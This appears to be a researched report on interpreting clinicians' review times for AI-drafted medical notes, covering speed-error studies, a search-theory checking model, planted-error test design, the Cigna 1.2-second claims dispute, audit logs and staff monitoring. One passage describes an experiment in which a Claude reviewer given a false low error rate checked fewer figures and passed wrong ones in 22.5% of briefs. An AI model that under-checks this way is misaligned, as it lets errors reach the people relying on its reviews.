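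This is good evidence that having less time can cause misses, because the researchers decided which scans each radiologist had to hurry over. But the study included only five radiologists, and they were searching images from scratch instead of checking a finished text. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's criticism that many studies of speed and accuracy use few radiologists and scans, and that people then apply the results to all of radiology.

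Studies of routine work, where radiologists set their own pace, have found much weaker links between speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* covers a study that compared control reports with reports later found to contain discrepancies. The CT reports with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes, and the controls took 25.0. With 27 CT exams and standard deviations of 15 to 17 minutes, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several minutes.

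A larger study, *Computed tomographic colonography*, compared radiologists rather than individual reports. It measured how long each radiologist usually spent on scans they called normal, using 4,862 scans that took 30.5 minutes on average. Radiologists who took longer found slightly more polyps. The detection rate was 1% higher for each 16% increase in time, or about five minutes.

Measuring radiologists' usual reading time only on normal scans leaves out the extra time they spend describing polyps. If scans with polyps counted, thorough radiologists would look slower partly because they had found more. The same problem arises with AI drafts, because a clinician who finds an error takes extra time to correct it. An analyst can avoid it by measuring each clinician's pace on drafts without errors, then comparing that pace with how often the clinician catches errors in faulty ones.

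Workload, which is sometimes used as a substitute for time per case, can mislead because a longer list also gives more chances to make a mistake. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Even if every scan carried the same small risk, shifts with an error would tend to be busier. If the number of scans per shift had a standard deviation of about 21, this effect alone would produce the whole gap.

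### Auditors who sped up and users who skipped checks

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose whole job was checking documents. Ten auditors at Headway, an American network of mental health providers, graded notes from patients' first visits by marking 13 items as pass or fail. From August 2025, their software also showed a language model's recommended answer for each item, with its reasons. The average review time fell by 43 seconds, from 8.77 minutes over 9,711 notes to 8.06 minutes over the next 2,677.

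The researchers calculated a 95% interval of 17 to 68 seconds for the time saved, but they treated the notes as independent even though only ten people reviewed them. The study also had no comparison group, so the auditors might have become faster without the AI.

The study shows that the auditors' decisions changed, but it has no miss rate because nobody established the right answers for these notes. The average pass rate rose by about 2%, while changes for individual auditors ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. The largest shifts were on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time.

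One of those items was whether the note recorded the patient's history of trauma. Auditors passed more notes on it once they could see the AI's answers. McLeod and colleagues point out that clinicians may mention trauma in several places in a note, so an auditor could miss it. The AI may have helped auditors find those passages, or the auditors may have accepted its answers without looking. Either would shorten the review, so the 43 seconds can't be used to tell whether the checking got better or worse.

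In a survey of 126 health professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*) asked directly about checking AI outputs. Of those surveyed, 56 used generative AI for clinical documentation at least once a week, most of them ChatGPT. These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of AI outputs line by line before using them (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%), and 36 of them said they had come across at least one clinically relevant error.

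People may overstate how much they check, and the survey recorded neither review times nor errors that got through. The remaining 30% did not necessarily go into the record unread, since a user might skim a routine translation but read a discharge summary carefully.

Users who trusted AI more reported checking less, with a correlation of −0.31. Users who had found an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more outputs will also find more errors.

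### How much checking is worth the time

If clinicians spend less time on each draft this year than last year, they may have grown careless, or the drafts may have improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s, to separate the two. Suppose a draft contains one error and the reviewer looks for it steadily:

chance of finding the error within V minutes = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

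The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With a κ of 5 minutes, Lijo's example value, the reviewer's chances are:

| Checking time | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 95% |

The first five minutes of review raise the chance of catching an error by 63 percentage points, and the next five raise it by only 23. Eventually, another minute of checking can be expected to save less than a minute. To find that point, let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error during review, and c the minutes somebody will spend on its consequences if it gets through.

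After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × exp(−V/κ). One more minute will reveal such an error with a chance of about 1 in κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from another minute drops to one minute:

q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) ÷ κ = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

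The break-even error rate is q†. If the share of drafts containing an error is below q†, the best policy under the model is to check none of them. In Lijo's example, a repair takes 10 minutes and an error that gets through causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes, so the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

The table shows four reviewers in that example. The last one wrongly believes that only 2% of the drafts contain errors:

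| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Checking time | Drafts sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 4.3 min | 8.5% |

When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a well-informed reviewer rightly spends 11.5 minutes less on each draft. The share of drafts sent with an error doesn't change, because the reviewer uses the improvement to save time.

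The over-trusting reviewer also takes 4.3 minutes but lets ten times as many errors through. Including repairs, this reviewer spends about 12 minutes less per draft than if they had known the true error rate. Once the extra errors are also counted in minutes, the total loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. An auditor with only the review times couldn't tell this reviewer from the well-informed one with better drafts, because both take 4.3 minutes. To interpret a fall in review times, a hospital therefore has to measure how often the drafts are wrong.

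Lijo calculates that a hospital would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

The model also depends on whose harm from an error is counted. The 600 minutes cover everyone's time, but much of the harm from a wrong dose falls on the patient, and minutes are a poor measure of a serious injury. A reviewer who counted only 100 minutes of their own trouble would have a break-even rate of 5.6% and would stop checking drafts that a hospital would want checked.

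Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find it. The second assumption is doubtful for omissions. A clinician who has forgotten what the patient said about an allergy won't find the gap by rereading the note, however long they take. The formulas for time and cost depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo also proves that, for any detection curve, over-trust never makes a reviewer slower or reduces the errors that get through.

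### A test of the model on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each one in a company's official filing. Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the briefs. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

In one comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer always corrected the figure when it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the false rate made it check less but didn't make its checks any worse.

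In 96% of the reviews where Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none, whereas the formula predicts that effort changes gradually. Only the average effort across reviews rose smoothly with the error rate. If clinicians behaved like this, a hospital would see the spread of review times change, with a growing group of very short reviews, before the mean changed much.

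It is unknown whether clinicians behave like this. The AI reviewer was given exact penalties in its instructions and followed them, while a clinician has only a rough sense of how often drafts are wrong and how much an error matters.

The nearest human evidence Lijo cites is an experiment in which management consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Over-trust would produce this pattern, but Lijo notes that people who knew the error rate might also check little if a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them.

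### Planting errors in a simulated inbox

A hospital can run its own version of the Biro experiment and record how long clinicians spend reviewing the drafts. It should plant the errors in a simulated inbox, where the messages and charts belong to invented patients and replies are not sent. In a live inbox, any error that a clinician missed could reach a patient.

A hospital could start with the test environment for patient messages that Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. They built it at Johns Hopkins, separate from the live record system. It holds 6,941 real messages and lets staff see how a conversation would look with AI-drafted replies. It was built to test AI, not clinicians, so a hospital would have to add a timer for reviews.

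The test would also have to include patient charts. Clinicians and others who tried the Johns Hopkins system asked for more information about each patient so that they could judge the AI's output, and a reviewer has to know the correct dose to catch a wrong one. When real messages were used, the software that hid patients' identities sometimes also hid the names of medications. Using invented patients with complete mock charts avoids this problem.

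In *RadMatch* (2026), a test of how well software grades radiology reports, the researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the added false findings to be insignificant. If clinicians leave a trivial error in a reply, they may have seen it and decided not to correct it. Two clinicians who will not take part in the test should therefore rate each planted error for harm and difficulty beforehand.

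Omissions are hard to plant because facts are often repeated within clinical notes. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks. A reviewer who doesn't flag a planted omission may have read the same fact elsewhere in the note.

The drafts without planted errors also need checking. In the same study, language models audited 98 clinician-written notes and found at least one material discrepancy with the recorded conversation in every note. The standard was strict, but the result suggests that a draft can't be assumed correct just because a person wrote it. The hospital also can't use one clinician's review to decide whether another missed something. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* mentions a study in which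 human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between AI and people extracting data from records.

A good design uses two versions of each draft, one correct and one with a single planted error, and assigns them to reviewers at random. Researchers can then measure how often reviewers catch the error and how often they change something that was right. The second measure is necessary because a reviewer who rewrites every dose would otherwise seem to have caught every wrong one.

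The hospital should include several kinds of error, because a test with only conspicuous errors would make even careless reviewers look careful. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that left the same figure in a brief twice, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

The share of faulty drafts also affects the result. In the Biro experiment, 4 of 18 drafts (22%) had errors, which is probably more than clinicians see in ordinary work. Lijo cites research on visual search showing that people often miss rare targets, so a test with frequent errors may overstate the everyday catch rate. But if only one draft in 20 is faulty, a clinician has to review 200 drafts to see ten faulty ones. Making one draft in ten faulty, and spreading the test over several weeks, is a workable compromise.

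Clinicians should know that they are taking part in a test, but the hospital can ask them to handle the inbox as they normally would. Telling them to look for errors would change the task. The radiologists in *RadMatch*, whose job was to log errors, recorded an average of 2.7 per reading in reports with three or four planted errors. The physicians in the Biro experiment, who were answering messages, caught only a third of the planted errors. Some of the errors the radiologists recorded may not have been the planted ones, and the tasks differed in other ways.

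The simulated inbox should use the same start event, end event and inactivity cutoff as the live review clock. Otherwise the results can't be used to interpret a 20-second review in the live system. The analyst should stop the clock at the first edit or rejection, as when setting a cutoff.

### Working out what the test shows

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors in short reviews and 70 of 100 in long ones. The difference in catch rate is 30 percentage points, and its 95% interval is:

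0.70 − 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ± 0.13

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 43 points. It is very unlikely to be zero.

This calculation treats the 200 reviews as independent, which they are not if the same people did many of them. Suppose ten reviewers did all the short reviews and ten others did all the long ones, with each person doing ten reviews. If results from the same person were only slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the interval would widen to about 12 to 48 points. Even with independent reviews, the hospital would need about 390 faulty drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as catch rates of 45% and 55%.

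Results for one person are much less certain. A reviewer who catches 4 of 10 errors has an observed catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The reviewer might miss nearly all errors or catch most of them. Even if the reviewer caught 40 of 100, the range would be about 30% to 50%. Most hospitals could run a test large enough to compare short and long reviews across a department, but not one large enough to rank individual clinicians.

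The results can also give a rough estimate of κ. If the short reviews lasted 20 seconds and the long ones 60, the search model gives a κ of 39 seconds from the first group and 50 from the second. If every error were equally easy to find and reviewers worked alike, the two estimates should match apart from chance. A higher value in the long reviews could mean that those drafts were harder or that reviewers miss some errors however long they look.

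Difficulty is the main threat to the whole comparison, because reviewers choose how long to spend. They tend to give more time to hard drafts, which may keep more errors anyway. In this invented example, extra time helps with every kind of draft:

| | Caught in short reviews | Caught in long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 56 of 80 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard errors | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
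| All errors | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Longer reviews catch 20 percentage points more of both the easy errors and the hard ones. But overall they seem to catch 10 points fewer, because most of the hard errors were in the drafts that got long reviews. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that spending longer on a review makes clinicians miss more errors. The difficulty ratings made before the test allow analysts to compare errors of similar difficulty, and a regression can adjust for length and reviewer at the same time.

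The same pattern probably exists in live data. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to look for errors in drafted replies. The drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, against a comparison figure of 0.69. However, a larger share of their errors were subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent care. Clinicians may review these drafts quickly because they are mostly good, and still send patients the errors that are hardest to see.

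Adjustment can account only for measured differences. A clinician who knows a patient group well may be both faster and more accurate, and fatigue may make a clinician both slower and more careless. The hospital can test whether review time itself affects errors by assigning it at random, as Sokolovskaya and colleagues did with CT scans. Each clinician could review a randomly chosen half of the drafts under a time limit and the rest at their own pace.

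A randomised time limit shows how many errors get through when clinicians lose time they would have used, but not how many get through when they choose to be quick, because a clinician who approves a refill in 15 seconds may have needed only 10. To interpret the short reviews in its own logs, a hospital therefore also needs to know what share of errors clinicians catch when they set their own pace.

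## Using review times in audits, disputes and staff monitoring

People have already used short review times as evidence that doctors approved decisions without looking at them. The best-known dispute concerns the doctors that Cigna, a large American health insurer, employs to decide on claims. Their task resembled reviewing AI drafts because they had to approve or reject something that software had prepared.

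### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") uses software to compare the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If the codes match, Cigna pays. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can sign the denial.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took 10 seconds.

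ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second figure to internal company documents but does not explain how it was calculated. The figure did not come from a health record audit log. The company documents included a spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled.

A later article, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), gives more detail about such spreadsheets. It describes dashboards from January and February 2022 that gave each type of task a "handle time". Cigna said this was the average time its medical directors took to reach a decision. Debby Day, a former medical director, and others said it was the most time they were supposed to spend. If the 1.2 seconds was a handle time, it could be a measurement or a target. If somebody instead calculated the figure by dividing working hours by cases, its accuracy depends on how Cigna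 recorded the hours.

The case counts allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds. According to the spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day:

320 × 3,600 ÷ 121,000 = 9.5 seconds per claim

Even if this director did nothing else all day, the average time per denial could not have been much above 9.5 seconds. With 60-hour weeks, it would have been about 15 seconds. At an average of 1.2 seconds, all 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours.

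This check is reliable only if the counts are accurate. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the numbers were total denials. Cigna later said that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but would not tell them what was wrong with it.

### What an average hides when doctors sign in batches

Three medical directors denied 121,000, more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims, together at least 264,000 of the roughly 300,000 denials. The average review time therefore mainly reflects their reviews. A colleague who spent five minutes on each of 100 claims would have raised the average by only a tenth of a second.

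An average also hides how a doctor divided the time within a batch. Suppose a doctor signs 50 denials in 60 seconds, an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctor could have spent the minute in several ways:

| What the doctor did | Time on a typical claim |
|---|---|
| Looked at the codes on every claim in turn | 1.2 s |
| Studied one claim for 50 seconds and clicked through the other 49 | 0.2 s |
| Took a phone call, then signed the whole batch | 0 s |

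At 238 words per minute, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. That might be enough for a procedure and a diagnosis, but not for a patient's record. If all 50 claims were for the same vitamin D test, a doctor who knew the rule by heart could perhaps compare the codes at that speed.

If a hospital's system let clinicians sign several AI-drafted notes with one click, the log would hold only one signing event for the whole batch. Dividing the length of the session by the number of notes would give each note a review time that nobody measured. It is better to report the session length and the number of notes, then check whether the clinician had opened each note before signing.

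### Cigna's replies

Cigna first told the reporters that their article was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It later published a longer rebuttal, which said that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that medical directors review the claims where codes don't match. The rebuttal doesn't mention the 1.2 seconds. The 94% figure isn't evidence either way about whether doctors examined the claims they rejected, because it covers claims that no doctor had to review.

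In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its total claims, and that the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

In a May 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said it would not support the patients' claims anyway. Cigna said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna gave no other average in the filing, and its list does not include the patient's medical record.

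The two sides therefore disagree about what a proper review includes, as well as how long it takes. A few seconds may be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but even the 9.5 seconds from the rough check is far too short if the reviewer must also read the patient's record. A hospital that times the review of AI drafts will have the same argument unless it decides beforehand what a review has to include.

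A doctor who looks at the record can still make a bad decision. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in the patient in ProPublica's article. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then decided that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. Appeals would reveal few such errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

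### Where the litigation stands

Six patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, hoping to represent everyone whose claims it had denied through PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their main legal claim, which sought benefits under their health plans, and dropped three of the six from the case.

The judge let two other claims continue, one that Cigna breached its duty to plan members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and one that it violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge allowed them because Cigna's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. That reason concerns whether a doctor made the decision and includes no minimum review time.

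A fourth patient left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated August 12, so two remain. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked to have the patients file their arguments for a class action on October 29, 2026, with the last reply in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses.

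When the parties filed that schedule, the California court had not yet decided whether the 1.2 seconds was accurate or whether reviews that short broke any law. An event log from the PxDx screens, if Cigna kept one, could be more useful than an average review time because it might show whether a doctor opened the details of a claim before signing the denial, and how many claims each signature covered.

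### Audit logs in malpractice cases

Patients who sue a hospital can often obtain the audit log. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes several American cases in which patients or their families asked for one:

| Case | What the audit log was supposed to show | Result of the request |
|---|---|---|
| *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* | Whether the attending physician had reviewed the patient's records before discharge from the emergency department | The court granted it |
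| *Vargas v. Lee* | Whether the records were complete and unaltered after foot surgery that ended in an amputation | The court granted it for the period just after surgery |
| *Miller v. Sauberman* | Who first noted a patient's pressure ulcers, and whether anyone had changed the record | The court granted it, although the defendant put the cost at $250,000 |

*Gilbert* comes closest to the question of whether a clinician read an AI draft. A log with no sign that the attending physician opened the record before discharge would be strong evidence that the physician had not read it in the system, though the physician might still have discussed the patient with a colleague. If the log showed that the physician had opened the record for six seconds, the lawyers could argue about what someone can take in in that time and whether the physician had also looked at the record elsewhere.

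These rulings decided only whether the patient's side could see the log. The patient in *Vargas* also won the final verdict, but according to the *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, it is unclear how much the audit log contributed. So the case doesn't establish that a short viewing time, or a record nobody opened, is enough to win.

Proof that a physician never opened a document would establish only part of a negligence claim. The patient has to show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Suppose a physician signs an AI-drafted note without opening it, and the note leaves out an allergy. If another doctor later reads the allergy correctly on a separate list but still prescribes the wrong drug, the omission probably didn't cause the injury.

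The *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* finds no American statute or precedent that settles how much of the available patient data clinicians must review. A clinician who signs an AI draft takes responsibility for its text, so having no record of opening it is harder to excuse than it would be for an old note from another hospital. But if the draft appears automatically beside the patient's message, as it did in San Diego, the log would show that the clinician opened every draft. The strongest kind of evidence, a draft with no recorded opening, would then not be available.

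The order of events can be as useful as their duration. If a clinician sent a reply at 10:02 and first opened the relevant test result at 10:40, after the patient called to complain, the later viewing doesn't show that anyone checked the result before sending. An analyst should keep the individual rows of the log, because a daily total wouldn't show which event came first.

### How regulators treated the short times

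California requires insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine how spending only seconds on a review could comply, and that Cigna's practice should at least be investigated.

The Maryland Insurance Administration focused more on what the doctors did, saying that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output without additional review. By 2024, according to Rucker and Armstrong, the federal Department of Labor and a congressional committee had also opened inquiries.

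Jones sensibly treated a very short review time as a reason to investigate. The rules quoted in the dispute cover who makes the decision and how carefully, but set no minimum time per case. They also apply to insurance claims, so they don't determine how long a hospital clinician must spend on an AI draft. If a regulator asked a hospital to show that its reviewers exercise real judgment, records of the errors they corrected and the drafts they rejected would be better evidence than an average review time.

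### When managers use the times

Managers can also use review times to make people work faster. Cigna's dashboard included a score that, as far as Rucker and Armstrong could reconstruct it, worked like this:

score = (cases handled × handle time for that type of case) ÷ hours worked

This formula exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the medical directors and came within one or two percentage points for nearly all the others. Cigna said the formula might be wrong but did not explain how.

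The handle time for a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance, was four minutes. A doctor who spent six minutes on each request would handle 80 in an eight-hour day and score 67% by this formula. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%.

Day said the extra time went into finding mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended that Cigna refuse to pay for an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Finding that error earned no credit under the formula. When Day asked her managers how they measured quality, they turned the conversation back to productivity.

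Cigna disputes this account. It called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, though managers might talk to a doctor about a figure that was far out of line with colleagues'. It denied that pay depended on handle times.

Former medical directors described colleagues who kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on, which some called "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard the term and would not tolerate the practice. If the former directors are right, a time target encouraged the kind of review an auditor would want to prevent. Rucker and Armstrong also report that the pharmacy chain Walgreens removed speed from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some people alleged that judging them on speed could lead to dangerous mistakes.

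A hospital might start timing reviews to find AI drafts that nobody read, and a year later a manager might use the same records to ask why one physician takes twice as long as the others. To guard against this misuse, the hospital should decide in writing, before it collects any data, who may see individual times and for what purpose.

### Legal limits on watching staff

The law may prevent a hospital from collecting some of the data. In the Freiburg trial of AI-assisted discharge letters, labour and data protection law stopped Heilmeyer and colleagues from collecting individual physicians' baseline typing speed and workload, and detailed demographic data. Instead, they sent the physicians a voluntary survey about their training and attitudes to technology, which 25 of the 27 answered.

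The law still allowed some timing, and the researchers measured how long physicians spent editing each letter, with the approval of an ethics board and the physicians' formal consent. But without the baseline data, they were less able to tell whether AI users and non-users differed to begin with. Comparing each clinician with a personal baseline is the fairest method for an auditor, but it may also be the hardest to do legally because it requires the same kind of individual data.

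Rules on using clinicians' review times differ between countries, and consent to a research study doesn't automatically cover disciplinary use. A hospital that can't use individual times may still be able to measure them across whole departments. Group figures can show that reviews became much shorter after a software change, which is enough to justify a test with planted errors.

### How people can game review time

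Once clinicians know that somebody is timing them, they can change the number without reading any more carefully:

| What the clinician does | Effect on the measure |
|---|---|
| Leaves the draft open during a phone call | Raises any review time without an inactivity cutoff |
| Moves the mouse every few seconds | Keeps a clock with a 5-second cutoff running |
| Opens 20 drafts in the morning and signs them at noon | Can give each draft hours of dwell time |
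| Adds "Hi" and the patient's name to every reply | Puts typing in every keystroke log |

Some behaviors that inflate recorded review times are also ordinary habits, so they don't prove that anyone meant to deceive. An analyst can look for mouse movement without scrolling on a draft too long to fit on the screen, or for many drafts open at once under one user. Neither sign is conclusive, because a clinician may read a draft on a second screen or open several drafts to compare them.

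If a hospital disabled the "send" button for the first 20 seconds to prevent very short reviews, review times would become almost useless as evidence. The log would show the same 20 or 21 seconds for a physician who used to approve drafts unread after 8 seconds and for a colleague who needed only 12 seconds to read a short refill reply. Over 100 such replies, the colleague would also spend about 13 minutes waiting.

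Forced delays would still be worthwhile if they made people check more carefully, but the experiments on review speed described so far don't show this. Sokolovskaya and colleagues found that radiologists missed more when they had to hurry, but that doesn't mean people who are made to wait will use the time to look for errors. They may check another patient's results or look at their phone. In the alert experiment by Baysari and colleagues, students who kept an alert open longer were no more likely to respond correctly, though nobody forced them to wait.

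A hospital can test a delay before introducing it. It could use a simulated inbox with planted errors and randomly assign reviewers either a 20-second lock or no lock. If reviewers with the lock took longer but caught no more errors, the delay would have lengthened the logged times without improving the review.

### Wording a finding

An auditor's report should claim no more than the logs support. These wordings run from the strongest to the weakest:

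| Wording | What the records have to show | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| "The log shows no opening of the draft before the clinician signed it." | No opening event under that user, in a system where every opening creates one | Phones, preview panes, the scribe's own window, and whether a test opening appears in the log |
| "The logged time was too short to read the whole text." | All openings added together, without an inactivity cutoff, come to less than the fastest plausible reading time | The same gaps in the log, and whether the clinician already knew some of the text |
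| "The time was unusually short for this reviewer." | A time far below the reviewer's own baseline for drafts of similar length and type | Fresh memory of the visit, a routine draft, or an earlier check by a colleague |

For example, suppose a clinician had a 160-word reply open for a total of 4 seconds before sending it. The fastest reader in the experiments that Brysbaert reviewed would have needed about 6 seconds, so the second wording would be fair if the log was complete. If the clinician took 14 seconds and usually takes 41 over such a reply, only the third wording would fit, because some people could have read the text in 14 seconds.

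None of these wordings means that the clinician was careless. "Did not read the draft" is a stronger claim than the first wording, because the clinician might have read it somewhere the log doesn't cover. "Rubber-stamped" is stronger still, because it requires evidence about whether the clinician checked the draft, and a clinician can spend a long time on a review without checking.

Before blaming a reviewer for short review times, the auditor should look at the drafts. Two clinicians who don't know the review times could independently check a sample of the reviewer's signed drafts, mixed with drafts that colleagues signed, against the charts. If the reviewer repeatedly left in clear errors that colleagues usually corrected, the hospital would have evidence of poor checking that doesn't depend on review times. If the reviewer caught as many errors as colleagues did, the short times would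 look more like skill or familiarity.

The clinician should also see the log entries and the drafts, and have a chance to explain them. The hospital can often check an explanation such as "I read it on my phone" against the phone app's records. Even a strict cutoff flags some drafts that a clinician reviewed properly, so a single short review time should lead to a conversation at most. It is more serious if the log has no record of the clinician opening the draft, but the hospital should first repeat the clinician's steps with a mock patient. If the log doesn't record the test opening either, the hospital has to withdraw the finding.
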